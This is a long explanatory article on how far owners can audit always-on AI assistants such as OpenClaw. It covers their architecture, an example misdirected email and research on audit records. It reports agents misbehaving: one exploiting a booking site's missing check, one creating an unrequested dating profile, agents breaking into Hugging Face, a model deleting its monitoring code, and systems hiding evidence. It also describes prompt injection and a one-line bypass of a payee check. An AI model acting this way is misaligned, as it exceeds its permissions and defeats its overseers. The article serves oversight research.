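# How far users can oversee and audit autonomous AI assistants built from many parts

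## What an always-on assistant consists of and what its user can see

An always-on assistant is an AI agent that keeps running and can act without a new request from its user. Like a chatbot, it responds to typed questions, but it also answers messages from other people and starts work at set times or when an email or file arrives. Its user usually connects it to real accounts, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a folder of business documents, so it can send and delete things while the user is asleep.

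Unlike someone who types a request and reads the answer, a user whose assistant acts overnight sees neither what triggered the action nor its result, and has to rely on whatever records the software kept. People disagree about whether such records can show what the assistant did, what caused it and who should answer for it. The disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how the software works.

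OpenClaw is convenient to study because its code and documentation are public. It is a free assistant that runs on the owner's own machine, communicates through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and calls an outside language model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. After several name changes, two of them in the last week of January 2026, it became OpenClaw. By early March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Steinberger announced in February that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, on 30 August 2026.

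### Model, harness and tools

A language model by itself can only take in text and produce text. The rest of the assistant is the harness, ordinary program code that builds prompts, runs tools, keeps memory and writes logs. A tool is a function the harness can run when the model's output calls for it, for example to search the web, open a file or send an email.

Before each model call, the harness adds a description of the available tools to the prompt. The model then produces either a plain answer or a tool call, which is a short structured text containing the tool's name and arguments (for an email: a recipient, a subject line and a body). The harness checks the tool call, runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a plain answer. Other agent software works the same way. For example, *Agent Loop*, part of the documentation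 for the Strands Agents toolkit, describes a cycle of reasoning, tool selection and tool execution.

When an assistant sends an email, the model writes a text request and the harness carries it out. Audits look possible largely because each such request, or tool call, passes through code where a developer can add a check or a log entry. But that code handles only the request, which doesn't show what caused the model to make it. Many models first write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, though that text may not explain the action.

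OpenClaw installs a local gateway process, though most people who install it expect a smarter chatbot, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The Gateway is the centre of the harness. It connects to the messaging platforms and passes each message to an agent runtime, which runs the loop, according to ppaolo's *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* describes one Gateway process that owns all session state (a session is one continuing conversation with its own stored history), while the desktop, web and terminal apps only query it. If the Gateway runs on a rented server, the current records are stored there, and the owner will not find them on her laptop.

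### One message from arrival to action

Suppose a contact writes to the assistant on Telegram. The developers set out what follows in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. Somewhat simplified, the sequence is:

1. The Gateway works out which session the message belongs to, saves the session's metadata and issues a run identifier with the time of acceptance.
2. The run waits its turn. OpenClaw handles one turn at a time within a session, so a message that arrives during a longer job may have to queue, or may redirect the job already under way, depending on the settings.
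3. The harness assembles the prompt from a base prompt, descriptions of the assistant's skills (folders of instructions for particular tasks), context files from the owner's workspace and any overrides for this run, together with the earlier conversation. Plugins, which are add-on code, can insert further text at this stage.
4. The harness calls the model. If a tool call comes back, the harness checks the arguments against the tool's expected format, lets plugins block or change the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This step can repeat many times.
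5. The harness turns the final text into a reply, drops anything that a messaging tool has already sent, and delivers the rest. If the model's whole final output is a fixed marker meaning "no reply", nothing goes out.
6. The run ends with a status of success, error or timeout. The harness has been adding to the stored text of the session along the way.

The contact sees one reply or none. Before that, the assistant has received a prompt assembled from half a dozen sources and may have made a long series of tool calls, any of which may have had effects outside the chat.

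### How work starts without the owner

In the Telegram case, someone other than the owner started the run by sending a message, and the assistant sent an automatic reply without involving the owner. Anyone allowed to write to the assistant can start a run, and their words go into the prompt next to the owner's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in a message or document and the model treats them as the owner's.

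Scheduled tasks are jobs the assistant starts at a set time or interval. OpenClaw now calls them automations, though older commands still use the name "cron", after the Unix scheduler. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the scheduler runs inside the Gateway, not the model, and keeps job definitions and run history in a database so that they survive a restart. The owner doesn't have to write the schedule. When someone asks for a similar job several times, the agent offers to make it recurring and restates it in plain words. The developers' example is a summary of overnight updates every weekday at 07:00. After the owner confirms, the agent creates the job and runs it once as a visible test.

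The developers deliberately made the job live as soon as the agent creates it. The scheduler monitors live jobs, reports failures and disables any job that keeps failing. Nothing monitors disabled jobs, so a job left disabled while awaiting confirmation would go unnoticed if the confirmation never came.

A heartbeat, which is looser than a scheduled task, is a periodic wake-up in which the model checks whether anything needs attention. In October 2026, OpenClaw's *Automation* described a heartbeat that ran in the assistant's main session every 30 minutes by default. That makes up to 48 wake-ups a day, and those with nothing to report can end without a message. The November version of the document describes a changed design, in which existing heartbeats become ordinary jobs that the owner can edit or delete.

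Other assistants make the same distinction between scheduled jobs and heartbeats. In Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, a scheduled job starts a new session each time, while a heartbeat runs inside an existing conversation with all its context. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the harness inserts the heartbeat prompt as a plain message in the user's role, so someone who later reads the conversation can't assume that the user typed every such message at that moment.

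An event hook is a rule that starts code or a model call when something happens. OpenClaw uses "hook" for more than one mechanism. Its internal hooks are scripts that run on events within the assistant, such as a session reset, and its plugin hooks are code inside the loop that can, for instance, block a tool call. Webhooks let another service start a run by sending a web request to the Gateway. Incoming mail can also start work. OpenClaw supports Gmail through Google's Pub/Sub notification service, and the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describe a second route for mailboxes that use the common IMAP protocol. The IMAP route is off by default, accepts only authenticated mail from senders on the owner's list, and starts a restricted reader agent that cannot send or modify mail. An owner who wants an incoming invoice to trigger an outgoing email must therefore let another part of the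 assistant send it.

The same release added triggers that wait for a condition. The Gateway checks the condition at intervals of 30 seconds or more and starts a run only when the condition is met. Job history records the checks and the matches, but it does not list a separate run for each check that found nothing.

One run can lead to others. Model calls are chained when the output of one becomes input to the next, sometimes in another agent. Any loop with a tool call in it is already a short chain, and the harness adds calls that nobody requested. If a turn ends after tool work without an answer, OpenClaw can call the model once more, without tools, to write one. If a scheduled run returns only an interim remark such as "on it", OpenClaw prompts once more for the actual result. When a session grows too long for the model's input limit, the harness replaces its older parts with a shorter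 summary (compaction), and later calls work from that summary. A plugin can also take over a turn before the model call and supply the reply itself, so the text that looks like the assistant's answer did not come from the model.

A sub-agent is a second agent that the assistant starts and gives part of a task. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, as packaged with version 2026.5.7, describes the purpose as parallel work, so that research or a slow tool can run in the background without blocking the main conversation. The sub-agent has its own session and announces its result to the chat that asked for it. If the first agent puts the wrong account number in the task description, the sub-agent may follow the description exactly and still cause harm.

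Lasting memory connects runs that are days apart. *How does OpenClaw work*, a guide from the web-hosting company GoDaddy, lists three text files in the workspace: AGENTS.md for the agents and their routing rules, SOUL.md for personality and standing instructions, and MEMORY.md for long-term facts and preferences. OpenClaw's developers call instructions "standing orders" if they grant the agent permanent authority over some area of work. These typically sit in AGENTS.md, and the harness puts them into every session, so they can authorise an action such as sending an email months after the owner wrote them.

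For a while, OpenClaw ran an experiment called inferred commitments, in which the software extracted follow-ups from conversations and raised them later through the heartbeat. The developers removed it in v2026.8.1 and now tell users to create an explicit automation instead. This makes follow-ups easier to audit, because an auditor can look up the definition of an explicit job, whereas an inferred follow-up had no definition beyond the chat it came from.

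### What the owner can look at

An owner sees the assistant's chat messages without having to look for them, and they sometimes reveal a lot. In August 2026 Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quoted an OpenClaw assistant that had been working on an Australian gym's booking site. The assistant reported that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation, that it had tested this on the person at the top of a waiting list, and that its user had moved from fourth place to third. The user could learn of this because the model included it in a reply, but a run that ends silently adds nothing to the chat. Background runs that fail do not put the usual "no answer" notice in the chat either, although OpenClaw records the failure elsewhere. Until version 2026.11.3, which Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) dates to 10 November, even a run that somebody was waiting on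 could end as a success although a tool had failed.

A session transcript is the stored text of one session, including prompts, tool calls and results. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the harness writes transcripts as append-only entries, including compaction summaries, in a separate database for each agent. Each entry has an identifier and points to its parent, so the entries form a tree. The assistant's history tool returns a shortened and filtered view, while the raw text is in the transcript on disk. A sub-agent's transcript is separate from that of the agent that started it. When a sub-agent started by command finishes, the chat gets one completion message.

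Job history covers scheduled work. Since v2026.8.1, it has recorded separately whether a job ran, whether its result reached anyone, and whether the whole request was complete. A job can run without error and still count as a failed request because the message never arrived. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, a link in a notification opens the run it refers to, even if many newer runs have followed.

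The way OpenClaw records task history is less settled. As late as August 2026, it had a background task ledger that tracked all detached work in one place, including sub-agents and isolated scheduled runs. By November the developers had removed the ledger and each part of the system managed its own runs, so an owner who had used the ledger would have to learn where to look again.

Memory files are the easiest part to read because they are plain text. They show what the assistant currently carries from one session to the next, but unless the owner keeps old versions, they don't show who added a line or when. OpenClaw also keeps memory indexes, which, according to OpenClaw's *Database layout*, are stored in the same per-agent database as the transcripts.

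The last place a user can look is the audit ledger, a separate, structured list of what ran, when and how it ended. OpenClaw's *Audit records* describes it as the place to find out who ran an agent or a tool. The ledger leaves out the content of messages, and OpenClaw's *Audit history* warns that it is evidence of what the software recorded, not proof of what happened. OpenClaw offers it as a small index across runs, to use alongside transcripts, job history and ordinary logs.

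### Oversight, auditing and accountability

Oversight is a person's ability to observe, understand and, where needed, correct or stop the assistant. Even with this much on record, an owner who can read every log entry but cannot stop a run before it sends an email has only partial oversight.

Auditing means comparing evidence of what a system did with a rule or an instruction and reaching a judgement, mostly after the fact. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for another person to reconstruct and judge its behaviour. Accountability is the ability to determine whether people and systems followed the rules, and to assign responsibility when they did not.

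Observability is a separate concept, though product pages often list it with the others. In engineering, it means how much an operator can tell about a running system from signals such as logs, timings and error counts. An assistant can be highly observable and still be hard to audit. For example, a log may show that the mail tool ran at 14:07, took two seconds and returned no error. That may be enough for an engineer looking for a fault, but an auditor also needs the content of the email, the rule that applied to it, and some reason to believe that nobody has altered the log.

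Responsibility can be assigned without evidence. For example, a contract could make the owner liable for whatever her assistant sends. That would determine who pays, but not what went wrong or whether anyone broke a rule.

### The misdirected email

Suppose the owner of a small bookkeeping firm runs an always-on assistant. It summarises her mail at 07:00 each day and automatically answers messages from clients and suppliers. When an invoice arrives, an event hook starts a run that reads it. A sub-agent has permission to send email. Her standing orders allow the assistant to deal with routine payment questions. On Thursday a supplier receives an email containing a client's bank details. The owner finds out when the supplier rings her.

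Several quite different histories could lie behind that email. The supplier may have asked which account to use, and the automatic reply may have taken the answer from the wrong thread. Two invoices may have arrived together, so that one run read both. Or the morning summary on Tuesday may have saved the client's details to memory, from where they entered the prompt on Thursday. It is also possible that compaction ran two names together, or that the supplier's message contained text written to extract the details. The email would look the same in every case. The owner wants to know four things:

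- **What started it?** It could have been the supplier's message, the invoice hook, the 07:00 job or a heartbeat, and the sub-agent that sent the email may be two or three steps away from whichever it was.
- **What had it read?** The bank details got into a prompt somehow, through a mail, an attachment, a memory file, a summary or the task description that the sub-agent received.
- **Which instruction allowed it?** The owner permitted routine payment questions. She did not mention bank details, and the sub-agent may never have had her sentence in its prompt.
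- **Who is responsible?** The candidates are the owner, the developers of the harness, the author of a plugin, the company that trained the model and perhaps the supplier.

The last two have already come up in a real case. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, said that he had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for AI agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches, which he had not explicitly told it to do.

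## Four views on whether users can audit these assistants

Once Luo found the dating profile, he knew what his agent had done. It was harder to tell why the agent had made the profile and whether anything he had written permitted it. People who build and study this software disagree about how far he could have answered those questions. Some think better engineering would make the answers available, if developers kept the right records. Others reply that even a perfect record of actions leaves out the reasons, because nobody can determine those by inspecting the model. Some would restrict the assistant until someone can check it, so that less depends on investigating afterwards. Others think the owner of an assistant, like Luo, is the wrong person to audit it, because owners have neither the access nor the time. A person can hold more than one of these views.

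### Engineers can build auditability in

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state the case most bluntly in *Auditable Agents*, writing that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". In their example, which is close to the bookkeeper's, the recipient of an email from a company's agent reports that it disclosed something it should not have. An auditor should be able to establish what happened, whether the system followed its policy, and who or what was responsible.

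This looks achievable because of what they choose to audit. They don't ask for a record of everything inside the model. They want a record of each action that a policy might cover, such as a tool call, a file operation, an approval or a handover to another agent, and the harness can log all of these. Nian and colleagues set five conditions for the record, one of which is protection against later edits, and treat them as design requirements. They also point out that many failures start outside the model, for instance when an external service changes or someone updates a skill. So better training would not be enough: "Even a perfectly aligned model embedded in a poorly instrumented agent system remains unauditable." (An aligned model is one that behaves as its developers and users intend.)

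*Right to History* (2026) adds that a person should be able to prove to third parties what her agent did. It argues that developers have built "the policy layer but not the evidence layer". Existing software can refuse an agent permission or pause it for approval, but these controls leave no record that an outsider could verify. If the bookkeeper's client hires a lawyer, a file that the bookkeeper could have edited on her own computer will not help her much.

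*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) proposes a graph for each run, leading from the user's goal through planning steps, data sources and approvals to the final action. It lists as an open research question which structures of this kind could make agents accountable "without requiring full model interpretability". *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) presents a method that uses only the logged interaction, so it can be applied to many kinds of agent. That would suit an owner who rents her model from a company and can't look inside it.

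Some owners hold a simpler version of this view. In MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026), Federico Viticci praised the assistant for keeping its settings, memories and instructions as folders and text files on his own Mac mini. "I can always inspect what's going on behind the scenes," he wrote, and he could ask for changes if he didn't like what he found. He could do much less with the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps. But the agent can also change those files, and Viticci's wrote itself new skills when he asked, so the files are weak evidence of its past actions.

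### A record of actions leaves out the reasons

Suppose the bookkeeper has every record that Nian and colleagues ask for. She can see that the supplier's message arrived, that the prompt also contained a client's file, and that the model then produced a tool call with the bank details in it. She still doesn't know why it did so. It may have mixed up two clients or followed an instruction that someone hid in the message. In the first case she should keep client files apart, and in the second she should worry about who can write to her assistant.

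*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes this argument about a more alarming case. A company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But if the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter. The post calls a bad action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent. Because "behavior underdetermines motivation", a log of actions could look the same in both cases.

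"Motivation" may be the wrong word. According to a passage that the post credits largely to Jack Lindsey, a model may have a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another, so intuitions about people may not apply to models. The post therefore limits itself to simple factors that help explain what a model does across many situations.

The obvious place to look for an assistant's reasons is its chain of thought. METR, a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, argued in March 2025 that AI reasoning should be legible and faithful, according to METR's *Updates*. Stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the output. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even with a monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about an agent, investigators would still need to read the agent's reasoning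 to know which questions to ask. It credits this argument mostly to Rohin Shah.

Others who hold this view look to interpretability, the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that a lack of transparency "undermines auditability and accountability", and that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning paths or intermediate states. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that human officials have to document their decisions, but that this gives accountability "for what experts say they did, not for what they actually did", whereas overseers could in theory examine an AI system's actual reasoning. The article concedes that current techniques give only limited insight into large models. The bookkeeper could not apply them to a model that runs on another company's servers.

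However, some of what is hidden from users happens outside the model's inner workings. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists things users can only infer, including the agent's uncertainty, its intermediate plans, tool failures and sub-agent activity. A harness can log tool failures and sub-agent activity. Uncertainty is harder to log because the harness receives only the text the model produces.

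### Restrict the assistant until someone can check it

An always-on assistant has other people's messages in its prompts and a memory that changes from day to day, so it might do more things than anyone can review. But it is possible to limit what it can do until what remains is small enough to check.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, takes this furthest. He designs software for healthcare billing, where mistakes can break the law and an auditor may ask about any decision. He writes that language models behave unpredictably even when they are right, and he wants "to prove that bad behaviors can never happen". In his design, agents can only propose changes, and a central component accepts a proposal only if it preserves every declared rule. The rules therefore hold even if an agent hallucinates or follows a prompt injection.

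He claims this only for some fields of work. If someone writes a rule that doesn't match the real policy, the system will enforce the wrong rule. And because real software has bugs, he advises builders to add a separate layer that watches for the behaviour his proofs rule out. If the bookkeeper had thought of it before Thursday, she could have used a rule that no message to one business may contain another's account number. That rule would have stopped Thursday's email, whatever the cause.

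Others favour restriction without relying on proofs. VentureBeat quotes Gavriel Cohen, speaking for NanoClaw, the small alternative to OpenClaw that he made. He would not let an agent "run wild" on his machine, and he thinks that an agent running directly on a computer will always find a way out. NanoClaw therefore runs agents in containers, isolated compartments of the computer, so that a successful prompt injection affects only one container and its messaging channel. Cohen also objected to the size of OpenClaw, which had close to 400,000 lines of code and hundreds of dependencies when he first looked at it.

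Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had similar doubts about running OpenClaw. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes him as liking NanoClaw because its core is about 4,000 lines long and so feels "manageable, auditable, flexible". Karpathy uses "auditable" more narrowly than *Auditable Agents* does, to mean that he can read the program. He can learn from the code which tools the agent has and what has to happen before one runs, but the code does not include the language model that chooses among them.

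Restricting an assistant also makes it less useful to its owner. Viticci enjoyed OpenClaw because it would build almost any new ability he asked for, including ones that transcribed his voice messages and replaced a paid automation service. An assistant limited to abilities that someone has already checked could not do this.

### Users cannot carry the burden

The bookkeeper won't write a formal model of her business or study the inside of a neural network, and on the fourth view she shouldn't have to. That work belongs to the companies that develop and deploy agents, and to investigators independent of them.

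On 28 July 2026, METR argued for independent investigations into the root causes of AI incidents. OpenAI had recently disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said companies should log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It said independent researchers should lead the investigations or at least review them closely.

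METR wants an investigation to establish the extent of the misbehaviour, including which models took part and what safeguards were active. It should also establish whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies worked together, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. To identify the causes, investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They might also remove parts of the training data to see what changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first, so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

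An owner has almost none of this access. If the cause lies in training, no log on her computer goes back far enough. Even the developer can be slow to notice. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were behind the break-in.

Painter (2026), METR's president, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers also need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, that "No single actor can ensure the reliability, security, and trustworthiness of AI agents." They divide responsibility for managing the risks among developers, deployers, cloud providers and the open-source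 community.

That division may not relieve the bookkeeper of much, because she is arguably the deployer if she installs OpenClaw on her own server and connects it to her clients' mail. METR's proposal reserves deep investigations, which take weeks, for the most serious incidents, so nobody would investigate one misdirected email that way.

Outside investigators can also lack access. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms when the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in. It limited them to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this is voluntary and that the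 companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

### Where the views fit together

People who want to know a model's reasons need records at least as much as anyone else. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* asks for saved transcripts and file-system snapshots as a minimum, because its main technique is to recreate the situation, change one thing and see whether the model still acts the same way. Even good records may not be enough to recreate the situation if the agent used live outside services, which will have changed since. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* likewise treats interpretability as an addition to logs and policy records.

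Restriction and record-keeping also support each other. A checkpoint that can block an email can also record what it blocked and under which rule, and Sterling's central component logs every refusal with its reason. Nian and colleagues regard checks before execution as one of the main ways to make auditing feasible, but they hold that auditing is still necessary when actions can be blocked. Someone still has to explain a blocked action, and an action the checkpoint allowed may turn out to be harmful.

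Independent investigators depend on the evidence the system kept before they arrived. On 6 October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect observability tools as critical to security. *Auditable Agents* raises a similar concern about later edits, and METR's warning suggests that the agent itself could make them. Bengio and colleagues combine the approaches. Their ten principles for managing agents include auditability, legibility, human oversight and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

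A user who is short of time and money has to choose which view to act on first. The bookkeeper could spend a free evening setting up better logs, or she could take away the sub-agent's permission to send email. I think removing the permission is the better place to start, because it would prevent a repeat even if she never learns the cause.

### Where they part

The disagreements come down to seven questions.

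1. What must a record contain before anyone can reach a verdict from it? Nian and colleagues leave the model's internal states out, while *Interpreting Agentic Systems* counts missing reasoning paths as a gap in accountability.

2. How much do the assistants' own logs keep? Viticci was content with files he could open and read. *Right to History* demands a record that outsiders can verify, and finds that existing agent software doesn't produce one.

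3. Can an investigator work back from a long record to a cause? *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* calls for a clear causal chain from the user's delegation to the final action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* expects several explanations to fit the same behaviour.

4. Does the reasoning that a model writes down explain what it does? If it doesn't, an owner loses the only account of the model's reasons that she can read without special tools.

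5. How many different things can an assistant do, and how much of that can anyone check beforehand? Sterling can prove that declared rules hold. Whether a household or a small firm could declare all the rules it needs is another matter.

6. How much can one person review, approve and stop? Readable files help only an owner who reads them, and a filter that waits for her approval works only if she looks at what she is approving.

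7. Who has to answer for the outcome, and what must they hand over? METR wants developers to open their models and training data to outsiders. Suhas Subramanyam, a US congressman whom The Indian Express interviewed, wants the law to require companies to report such incidents, which they now do voluntarily.

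## What a record needs before an audit can reach a verdict

Suppose the bookkeeper hires an auditor, and the assistant's log has an entry for Thursday's email. The auditor can confirm that the email was sent. She may also be able to tell whether it broke a rule and which part of the system was responsible, but that depends on what else the harness recorded at the time and whether anyone could have changed the record since.

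### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the finding an audit should produce and work back to the evidence it needs. They write a verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where *s* is the action under audit, *c* is the context in which it happened, and *ν* is the finding, either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The component or chain of components responsible is *r*, and *σ* is whatever protects the record against later changes. Each part depends on a different property of the record, which is where their five conditions come from. They call them the dimensions of auditability.

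Action recoverability concerns whether the record shows what the system did. Nian and colleagues use two measures, since an action can appear in a log without the details an auditor needs. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for each action, counting only the actions that appear.

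Suppose Thursday's run had four relevant actions. The assistant read the supplier's message, opened a client's file and gave a task to the sub-agent, which sent the email. If the log has no entry for giving the sub-agent its task, coverage is 3/4, or 75%. Suppose an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct an action (time, tool, arguments and result). If the log has all four for the email but only the time and tool for the two reads, fidelity averaged over the three logged actions is (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or 67%.

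Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, including retries, approvals and handovers. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the new version. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent got around a rule. Lifecycle phase coverage measures the share of phases that the record shows, and gap burden measures how much of the run, in steps or in time, falls in the missing phases. If a phase is missing from the log, an auditor may not know whether it never happened or the harness failed to log it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem. Explicit entries for the start and end of each phase might solve it.

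Policy checkability means that a machine could decide from the record whether the system followed a rule. It covers only structural policies, such as "this tool needs the user's prior approval". The framework leaves out rules that require judgement about meaning, such as a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of policies for which someone could decide from the record whether the system complied.

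To attribute responsibility for an action, an auditor needs a record of the whole chain linking the component that carried it out to the person it acted for. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record holds that chain. For Thursday's email, the chain might run from the sub-agent to the main assistant, then to the invoice hook, then to the owner who set up the hook. If the record has no entry for the main assistant's handover to the sub-agent, the auditor can't trace the chain past the sub-agent.

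Evidence integrity has four levels. At level 0, someone with access can change entries without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together. Level 2 adds a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. Level 3 adds digital signatures, so an outsider can verify entries without relying on the system that wrote them.

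A run counts as auditable if the main measures all reach thresholds chosen for that deployment. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting them, and they have not yet measured all five dimensions on one deployed system and reached a verdict. They argue informally that five dimensions are enough, because any sixth candidate either falls under one of the five, as timeliness does, or limits how auditors can collect evidence, as privacy does.

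### When a missing field leaves a rule undecidable

Checking a rule against a record can have three results: "comply", "violate" and "undecidable", which Nian and colleagues write as ⊥. "Undecidable" means the record lacks something the rule depends on, so neither "comply" nor "violate" would be justified.

They prove that a structural policy π is undecidable from a run's record if even one field it requires is missing from every entry that could help decide π.

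A policy is decidable only if the entries for the relevant steps, pooled together, contain every required field. A field missing from every entry is also missing from the pool. Nian and colleagues concede that this result, which takes two lines to prove, isn't deep, but it means that adding more entries of the same kind doesn't help. For example, entries without an approval field can't show whether anyone approved an action, no matter how many there are.

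For each email, the bookkeeper's log records the time, tool, arguments (including the recipient and body) and result. It has no field for approvals, where a piece of content came from, or what started the run. The table shows how six rules she might have wanted apply to Thursday's email, which went out at 10:40 to a supplier on her contact list.

| Rule | Fields needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No email between 22:00 and 06:00 | time, tool | complies |
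| Email only to addresses on the contact list | tool, recipient | complies |
| No message to one business contains another's account number | recipient, body | violates |
| The owner approves every email that contains bank details | body, approval | undecidable |
| Bank details come only from the recipient's own file | body, source of the details | undecidable |
| Heartbeats and scheduled tasks don't send email | tool, what started the run | undecidable |

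The auditor can decide three of the six rules, so the decidability rate is 50%. She knows that the email broke a rule, but not whether the owner approved it, where the bank details came from or what started the run. If the harness had also logged approvals, she could have decided four rules, or 67%. Adding an approval field on Friday would help with later emails but not with Thursday's, because later analysis can't recover information that left no trace.

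The percentage depends heavily on which rules the auditor counts. If she added ten more rules about office hours, she could decide 13 of 16, or 81%, but she would know nothing more about the bank details.

A record can also contain every required field and still leave a rule undecided. If the log did hold an approval from Thursday morning, the proposition would no longer apply, because the approval field would exist. But unless the entry identifies the email the owner approved, the auditor can't tell whether the approval was for this one.

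### Approvals and sources in recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether existing recordings of agents contain enough information to check rules about history. They used runs recorded by the makers of three public benchmarks: AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection; STAC, which consists of attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless; and R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled for safe and unsafe behaviour. They replayed these runs through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which events must occur.

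Their five general rules all have the same form. A risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out, requires an earlier approval. For deletions they write

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

which means that at every point in the run, if the agent takes a destructive action *a*, an approval of *a* must already have occurred.

MonPoly flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Kekatos and colleagues found almost no explicit approvals in the recordings: none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 in 483 STAC attacks and 2 in 571 R-Judge records. As a result, MonPoly flagged nearly every risky action, and a keyword search on tool names would have reached the same verdicts.

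An auditor following Nian and colleagues would want to know whether the approvals were missing from the recordings or never happened. In AgentDojo they could not have happened, because the user sends one message at the start, the agent then works alone, and none of the 68 tools requests approval. τ-bench, by contrast, is a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests and must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues found that 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%) contained the user's permission before the change.

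So an approval field is useful only if someone has a chance to approve. The counts come from benchmark recordings, not logs of assistants in daily use, so they aren't direct evidence about OpenClaw. But an assistant that acts on a heartbeat at three in the morning is in much the same position as an AgentDojo agent, because nobody can confirm an action unless the harness stops the run and waits.

None of the three collections had timestamps either, only the order of events, so an audit could not determine whether consent was less than 24 hours old, as a rule might require. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test such rules. In one of these logs, MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export when it was made 48 hours after consent.

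They also examined records of where content came from, which would show whether the bookkeeper's fifth rule was followed. In two banking runs, for example, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the attack it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. An auditor who sees just the final transfer can't tell the runs apart.

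When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only transfers to payees who had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient, false alarms on harmless GPT-4o banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, though the test included only 25 such runs. Detection of successful attacks fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across all the models in AgentDojo's recordings, the stricter condition removed 75 false alarms in banking and added none.

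This check was easy to bypass. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each run that presented the attacker's account as an ordinary directory entry. The line defeated the check in 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged, and in 99% of the office runs they tested with a similar rule for email recipients. They fixed this by trusting an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines then worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controls the tool being queried could still get past the check.

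The weak and strong versions of the check gave identical results on runs without an attacker. The bookkeeper could therefore use a log with a "source" field for months without noticing that anyone who emails her can write into it.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain (roughly, whose content it is). The harness has all of these when it calls a tool, so they expect recording them to add little overhead.

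### Recording what moves between prompt, memory and tools

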